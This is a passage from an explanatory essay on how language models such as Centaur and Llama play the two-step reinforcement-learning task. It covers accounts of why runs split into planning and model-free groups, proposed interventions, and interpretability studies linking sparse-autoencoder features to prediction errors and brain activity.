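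If every run had exactly the same leaning, near-certain choices would produce one group of nearly identical runs. But slightly different mixing weights are enough to produce opposite choices on some trials. On the worked trial from the beginning, where the dividing line is about 0.71, runs with weights of 0.65 and 0.78 would choose differently. A good fit would still find roughly those weights, because the two runs would agree on many other trials. Near-certain choices between ships can therefore create two groups in stay probabilities without creating peaks at fitted weights of 0 and 1. To create those peaks, the model would have to settle on one strategy for the run, much as Foster's models often worked out the right mixture in their reasoning and then argued for a single option.

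This account fits Centaur less well than it fits chatbots. Centaur's training penalised confident wrong predictions, and its predictions for the carpet players were far from certain. Its probabilities could still become more extreme when it plays alone, because its own choices may be more regular than a person's. If two groups appear while Centaur's probabilities for the ships stay between, say, 0.2 and 0.8, near-certain choices aren't the cause.

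Another result in Foster's study counts against feedback as a general rule. When the models made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier ones, five of the six switched letters on 80% to 99% of consecutive choices at a stated rate of 50%. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. The models were trying to meet a stated rate, which the two-step task doesn't have, but the result shows that seeing their earlier choices doesn't always move models further in the direction they started.

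### Different readings of the task

Some runs might use the ships' routes while others treat the planets as irrelevant. This could happen with the spaceship transcript in Centaur's training data, because the player has to work out each ship's usual planet from the trips.

Early trips can be misleading. If 70% of trips are common, most of a ship's first five trips go to the less likely planet in about 16% of runs. Over the first 15 trips, the figure falls to 5%. Bad luck at the start could therefore lead the model to misjudge where a ship usually goes in some runs, but this could explain the score of a 200-trial run only if the model kept that judgement after later trips contradicted it.

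When a model writes down its interpretation of a task, that text can affect its later answers. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a model that writes down the year before naming the current British head of state. It answers Queen Elizabeth if it wrote 2021 and King Charles if it wrote 2024. A model that reasons in text during the two-step task might likewise write early on that the ships' destinations are random, and keep relying on that sentence. Centaur writes only its choices, so any interpretation would have to be implicit in how it processes the text.

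*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asserts that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for model-based evaluation of the first choice. Some runs may still use the routes, because a network can learn a computation that nobody built into it. Finding out whether Centaur has done so requires testing its internal activity.

A simpler check is to read the probability Centaur gives to each planet's name after each choice of ship. If runs in the model-free group predict the planets as well as runs in the planning group do, they haven't missed the routes. They might still not use them to plan, like the people in Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment who responded faster after common transitions before they showed any sign of planning. If the model-free group stayed the same size after the prompt stated the routes and odds, that would be stronger evidence against the reading account.

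### Interventions that could separate the accounts

The table gives the expected effect of five changes under each account, assuming the runs initially form two groups. The entries are predictions from the reasoning above, not experimental results. Those for near-certain choices are based on the assumption that the wording of the prompt causes the initial leaning.

| Change | Imitation | Feedback | Near-certain choices | Different readings |
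|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 30 trials from a run in the other group | Run joins the other group | Run joins the other group | Run keeps the group that its wording favours | Run changes group only if the new trips change its reading |
| Do the same, but label those choices as instructed | Effect mostly disappears | Effect remains | Still little effect | Same as without the label |
| Raise the temperature | Groups take longer to form and move closer | Fewer runs get stuck | Groups merge if choices become uncertain | Both groups remain, with noisier choices |
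| State the ships' routes and odds | Both groups remain, probably with more planners | Both groups can remain | Both groups can remain | Model-free group shrinks or disappears |
| Train only on players with the same blend | One group | Two groups can remain | Two groups can remain | Two groups can remain |

The label in the second row matters because an instructed choice isn't evidence of the player's strategy, but a model that only copies patterns could copy it anyway. Centaur could have learned to distinguish instructed choices from free ones, since its training data, Psych-101, includes the horizon task, which has both. The spliced trials should use the same ship names as the rest of the run, and a control should splice in trials from the run's own group to check whether splicing itself affects the model's choices.

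No published study seems to have tried any of these changes on two-step runs and checked whether the groups changed. Asano and colleagues came closest to a splice when they replaced one person's record with another's, but they measured prediction error, not how the model played afterwards.

Wang and colleagues varied the temperature in their game with two equal planets. Gemini's share of choices for planet X had a spread between runs of 0.44 at temperature 0 and 0.36 at temperature 2, which is still twice the 0.18 found in people. They conclude that the models remain rigid across such settings. However, two of their four settings also restricted sampling to the smallest set of options with a combined probability of at least 50%. With only two valid answers, that set normally contains just the more likely one, so the temperature hardly mattered in those settings. Foster found that higher temperatures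 made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme but didn't bring any of the three openly available models to the stated rates.

Raising the temperature has little effect on a model's choices when the model is almost certain. Temperature divides the gap between the options' log-probabilities. Jang and colleagues calculate that turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of about 17, but the interface they used allows at most 2. Further training may work better. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to draw from the distributions they state. If a model's runs no longer divided into two groups after such training, with the prompts unchanged, that would support the near-certainty account.

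Suitable prompts already exist for the routes. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* contains a version of the two-step task without a story, in which one sentence gives the state that each option generally leads to. Running Centaur on this version with and without that sentence would change the information it has about the routes and almost nothing else.

Changing the training population takes more work, but researchers could do it with a small model and simulated players. They could fine-tune several copies on populations with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% planners, then let each copy play alone. If the imitation account is right, the share of planner-like runs should rise in step with the share of planners in the training population. Another copy, trained only on players with a mixing weight of 0.5, should produce a single group. If it produced two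 clear groups, something other than imitation would have to be the cause.

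## What measurements inside models add

Researchers can record every number that an open language model computes while it chooses a ship. They can also change these numbers and see what the model does next. This lets them check whether the model contains anything like the values and prediction errors in the learning equations. Earlier experiments with much smaller networks showed that choices alone can't answer this question.

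### Learning in activity and learning in weights

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, which carries its internal activity forward from one step to the next, on a version of the two-step task. At each step the network received the current state, its last action and the last reward. The training was model-free. It made actions more likely if they had led to more reward than expected, and used no map of the task.

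Each game lasted 10 trials. Each first action led to its usual place 75% of the time, and that usual place was the same in every game. One place, chosen at random before each game, gave a reward 90% of the time, and the other gave one 10% of the time. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and let it play new games. Its stay probabilities had the model-based pattern.

The network learned in two ways. During training, its weights changed gradually over many games. Within a game, only its activity changed, and this was reset to the same starting state before the next game. With the weights frozen, a reward on trial 3 could affect trial 4 only through this activity. The weights determined how the activity responded to a reward, so they implemented a second learning procedure, which could be very different from the one that had trained them.

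Another experiment in the paper shows how different the two can be. The network chose between two slot machines whose chances of reward changed slowly in some games and quickly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard value-learning model to the choices and found a higher learning rate in the games with quick changes, although the network's weights were frozen in both. The same training method also produced different learning procedures depending on the training tasks. Networks trained on pairs of machines whose chances always added up to 1 did well on such pairs, but did worse on pairs with unrelated chances than a network trained on those.

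"Model-free" can therefore describe the method that trained a network, the procedure the trained network carries out, or the pattern in its choices, and one doesn't imply the others. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* scores Centaur zero for learning from feedback, partly because its weights don't change during the task. By that standard, the 2016 network would also score zero, although it adjusted its choices to the rewards in each game.

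The model-based pattern doesn't show that the network planned, either. Since the routes never changed, the network could have worked out which place was rich and applied a fixed rule learned in training, like the latent-state agent of Akam and colleagues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge other possible interpretations and cite Akam and colleagues.

### Both patterns from one training objective

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, got both patterns from a single system without programming either strategy into it. Their system has two policies, which are rules that give each action a probability. The policy $\pi$ makes the actual choices, and $\pi_0$ is a simpler default. Training maximises

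$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\bigl[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\bigr].$$

The first term is the expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ is the amount of information needed to describe the default policy, and $L(\pi\mid\pi_0)$ measures how far the actual choice probabilities depart from the default. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much these two quantities count against reward. Both policies are recurrent networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. Only the default network has noisy connections and a penalty that favours simplicity.

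Moskovitz and colleagues trained this system on a two-step task in which the routes sometimes reversed and a cue signalled each reversal. With some settings, $\pi$ developed the model-based pattern and $\pi_0$ the model-free one. Taking the routes into account earns a little more reward but requires a more complex policy, so the penalty pushes the default towards repeating rewarded actions.

The stay probabilities in the earlier table of three agents show when the planner's policy conflicts with the model-free agent's. After treasure on a common trip, the planner stays with a probability of 0.62 and the model-free agent with 0.78, so the planner diverges from the model-free default by only 0.07 nats (a unit of information). After treasure on a rare trip, the planner's probability is 0.38 and the divergence rises to 0.37 nats. Since most trips are common, a model-free default approximates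 planning closely on most trials.

When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the network for $\pi$ and let the default choose, behaviour became less model-based. With many other settings, the choices showed a graded blend instead of a clean division.

They did build in two networks and a penalty that makes one of them simpler, but not a planning procedure or a model-free update for choosing between the first-stage actions. The account explains how both patterns can coexist in one system. It doesn't explain two groups of runs, because $\pi$ makes the choices in every run. The runs would divide only if the balance between the policies differed from run to run, and the theory gives no reason for that when the weights are fixed.

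### Prediction errors inside Llama

Experiments on small networks show what is possible, but not what happens in a large language model. Demircan and colleagues looked for learning signals inside Llama 3 70B as it played their simplified two-step game, which has no rare trips. The model processes text in 80 successive blocks, each of which reads from and adds to a shared set of 8,192 numbers per token, called the residual stream. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because the model usually spreads a concept over many of them and uses the same number for several unrelated concepts.

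A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-describes this activity in terms of features that are easier to interpret. It works in two stages:

1. An encoder converts the 8,192 numbers into a list of feature strengths and sets any negative strengths to zero.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers as a weighted sum of the active features.

Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the total strength of the features, so only a few features tend to be active at a time. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block, on 18,000 recorded states from the two-step game.

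They then compared the features with the prediction errors of a Q-learning model fitted to Llama's choices. Q-learning uses the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

which extends the prediction error for a single reward. It adds the value of the best option in the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The first choice in this game never brings a reward directly, so an error there means that the player has reached a better or worse state than it expected.

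The best-matching feature, in block 34, correlated with this error at 0.58, so the two shared about a third of their variation. In the example runs that Demircan and colleagues plot, both the feature and the error jumped when the rewards or the routes changed.

To test whether Llama used the feature, the researchers replaced the activity in block 34 before each choice with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with that feature set to zero. Llama then earned less, and Q-learning described its choices less well. The replacement itself could have caused some damage, because an autoencoder never reconstructs activity perfectly. But switching off the least correlated feature in the same block did not make the choices any less like Q-learning. Forcing the best-matching feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the match between later features and the Q-learning model's values and errors.

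A second task gave a similar result. Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid and predicted the next move. It predicted the same moves better with the true rewards in the text than with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the prediction error made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off four unrelated features had little effect.

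### Why a prediction error doesn't identify the strategy

These experiments are good evidence that Llama uses something like a prediction error, but they don't show that its choices are model-free. In the standard equations, a model-based planner also learns the value of each alien from prediction errors. The two strategies differ in how they value the first choice, and in a game without rare trips they usually end up giving it similar values.

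A basic Q-learner and a planner should differ briefly after a reward changes. Suppose going left leads to the Apple state, where the best option has always given 1 point, and ignore discounting. The option then gives 0 points. With a learning rate of 0.5, its value falls to 0.5. The Q-learner still gives "left" a value of 1, because it updates that value only when it next arrives at Apple. On that arrival, it has a prediction error of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The planner has already lowered the value of "left" to 0.5, so its prediction error on arrival is 0. The two therefore predict different activity at the same point in the text. Demircan and colleagues included games with such changes but did not report this comparison with a planner.

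Their third task shows that prediction errors can even help to build a map. Llama read 401 steps of a random walk among 15 places, arranged in three closely connected groups. There were no rewards. Its features matched the longer-run expectations of a successor representation (max r = 0.62) better than they matched a plain table of single steps (max r = 0.49). They also matched the prediction errors used to learn the successor representation (0.60) much better than a measure of surprise based on the table (0.18). Switching off the best-matching error feature lowered Llama's accuracy in predicting the next place from 24.3%, about the best possible on a random walk, to 18.9%.

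In the random walk, the error signal is evidence that Llama was learning which places lead where. A model-free strategy doesn't use that kind of knowledge.

### Other ways to learn from reward in context

Later studies suggest that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from rewards without keeping a running value for each action. A transformer can look back at its good and bad attempts, so it doesn't need to reduce them to a single number. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. The model wrote several responses to a creative-writing task, and each received a reward of 1 or 10. Many heads attended more to the high-reward responses, and others to the low-reward ones.

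This is only a correlation. If the rewards depended on the quality of the writing, a head could have been responding to the writing rather than the reward. Giving the same responses different rewards would help show which one the head responds to.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer that learned from the experience in its context to solve new planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer stored intermediate results in its representations of past experiences and retrieved them when it had to choose. Neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning describes this strategy well.

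A language model could do something similar in the two-step task. While reading that ship X made a rare trip to Blue and found treasure, it could infer that ship Y usually goes to Blue, and store "favour Y" with that trial. At the next choice, it would only have to retrieve that result. Its stay probabilities would look model-based, even though it had planned before the choice.

Swapping the ships' routes would show whether a model uses stored results or plans at the moment of choice. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so later text can't change what they stored for earlier tokens. Results stored before the swap would therefore still favour the wrong ship. A planner would combine the new routes with the aliens' values when choosing, so it would adjust as soon as it had learned the new routes.

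*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of neurons carries much of the reward information in language models. Some encode value, and others, called "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells with a similar role, encode prediction errors. The positions of the value neurons carried over between datasets and models, and interventions supported their link to reward. But the study concerns reasoning, where such neurons can indicate how confident a model is in its answer, and it leaves open whether they also track the value of a spaceship in a game.

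### A mixing weight that changes from trial to trial

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used activity inside a language model to develop a new account of human choices. They sorted the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, into 270 groups with similar activity and described each group's function. They then selected people for whom a language model predicted choices in the two-step task better than the usual blended model did. An agent based on GPT-5.2 received these people's choices, the blended model's fits and summaries of Gemma's activity, and proposed new mechanisms. A second agent turned these mechanisms into code.

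One of the proposals was a mixing weight that changes on every trial:

$$\ln\frac{w_t}{1-w_t} = k_0 - k_1 u_t - k_2 v_t + k_3 n_t + k_4 m_t .$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the weight. On the right, $u_t$ is the uncertainty about the routes, $v_t$ is the recent size of prediction errors, $n_t$ is how many times in a row the person has made the same choice, and $m_t$ records whether they missed the last response. The $k$ values are fitted. If they are positive, people plan less when the routes are uncertain or the outcomes are surprising, and more when they keep repeating the same choice.

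Sun and colleagues tested the new model on people whose data the agents had not used. The scores below are Akaike information criteria averaged over people, where lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual blended model | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| New model designed from choices alone | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| New model designed from choices and Gemma's activity | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

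The test is weaker than "held-out participants" suggests, because Sun and colleagues fitted all 24 parameters to each new person's complete set of choices and calculated the score from those same choices. Only the penalty for extra parameters guards against overfitting, so the result depends on the size of that penalty. The two datasets contain about 250 and 400 choices per person, so under the stricter Bayesian information criterion the five-parameter model would score better by roughly 60 points in both. Sun and colleagues also did not run a significance test on the difference.

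Even if the new model is better, the changing weight may not be the reason. The agents also added forgetting, random lapses, several kinds of repetition and other terms, and the reported scores are for the model with all of these included. The model designed from choices alone also had a balance between strategies that shifted with prediction errors, so the idea of a changing weight didn't require measurements from inside Gemma. A changing weight is a reasonable hypothesis about people, and it would matter for the analysis of runs because a single fitted $w$ averages over such changes. These results are not evidence that a language model's own weight changes from trial to trial.

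### Predicting brain activity

*Centaur* compared the model's internal activity with human brain scans, using data from 94 people who each made 300 choices in a two-step task. The task was presented either with the magic-carpet story or in an abstract version, and neither version was in the model's training data.

They recorded Centaur's residual stream before each choice and after each outcome, and reduced these recordings to the main directions of variation. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression on two blocks of scans to predict the strength of the brain response from the recordings, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activity predicted the brain responses better than Llama's did, and both did much better than the variables of a traditional cognitive model. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Centaur's correlation peaked at about 0.37.

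The comparison with Llama is the most informative because the two models have the same architecture and process the same text. Fine-tuning on human choices evidently made it easier to extract some information that also affects the brain. This information could be about planning, but it could also be about whether the person had just received a reward or was about to repeat a choice. The comparison with the cognitive model is less fair, since a large network provides a regression with far more predictors than a few values and errors do.

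Sun and colleagues' results suggest that much of the predictive information isn't specific to planning. They analysed ten of the same 94 people and got an average correlation of 0.355 with Gemma's feature groups. BERT, an older language model with no training on human choices, reached 0.339, so most of that accuracy doesn't require a model that learned to choose as people do.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* makes a related argument with a much less convincing experiment. General-purpose models played the two-step task and also wrote down a predicted response for each of 14 brain regions at every decision. The average correlations with the human data were 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. But the instructions included an example of a brain response across those 14 regions, so the models had already seen what a typical pattern looked like.

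These correlations also measure something different from Centaur's. They compare regions with each other at a single decision, while Centaur's regression had to predict how activity in one region varied over time. If visual regions always respond strongly and another region always responds weakly, a model can get a high correlation across regions by writing the same 14 numbers every time, without predicting any change from one decision to the next. The paper acknowledges that the two results are not directly comparable and that its models may have partly reproduced the example. Scoring the unchanged example against every decision would be a useful baseline.

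The experiment therefore doesn't show that Centaur's result is easy to reproduce. The paper's broader objection is still sound, because two systems given the same information about a task can have correlated activity while processing it differently.

### Why an intervention is stronger evidence

The same problem affects correlations within a single model. Suppose a feature only records whether the last trade brought treasure. Because the chances of treasure in the original game stay between 0.25 and 0.75, the prediction error depends mostly on the reward. If treasure comes half the time and expectations vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the feature has a correlation of about 0.95 with the prediction error, even though it doesn't encode expectations. A researcher can check for this by looking only at trials with treasure, where a real prediction error should be smaller when the player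 expected treasure.

Even a feature that passes this check may have no effect on the choice, because a model can represent a quantity that its later computations don't use. Changing the feature and seeing whether the choices change tests this directly, so the effect of switching off Llama's error feature is better evidence of its role in the choice than its correlation of 0.58.

Switching off a feature that carries reward information would not by itself distinguish a planner from a model-free learner, because both need that information and would do worse without it. Switching off a feature can also have no visible effect even if the model normally uses it, because other parts of the network may compensate. In the random-walk task, after Demircan and colleagues switched off a feature matching the prediction error, features matching it quickly reappeared in later blocks.

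A better test would change a feature that has opposite effects under the two strategies. In the trial worked through at the beginning, ship X makes a rare trip to Blue and finds treasure, with a prediction error of 0.5. If a researcher doubled the error to 1, the alien's value would rise to 1 instead of 0.75. The probability of choosing X again would then increase from 0.78 to 0.92 for the model-free learner, but fall from 0.38 to 0.27 for the planner. Repeating this after common trips would provide a check, since a larger error should make both more likely to choose the same ship again.

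Researchers could apply the same test to Centaur's two groups of runs. If the groups use different strategies, strengthening the error after a rare trip should make one group stay more and the other switch more. If all the runs use the same graded strategy, it should shift both groups in the same direction. *Centaur* names sparse autoencoders as a promising way to study the model's internal representations, but no one appears to have published this experiment on the model's two-step runs.
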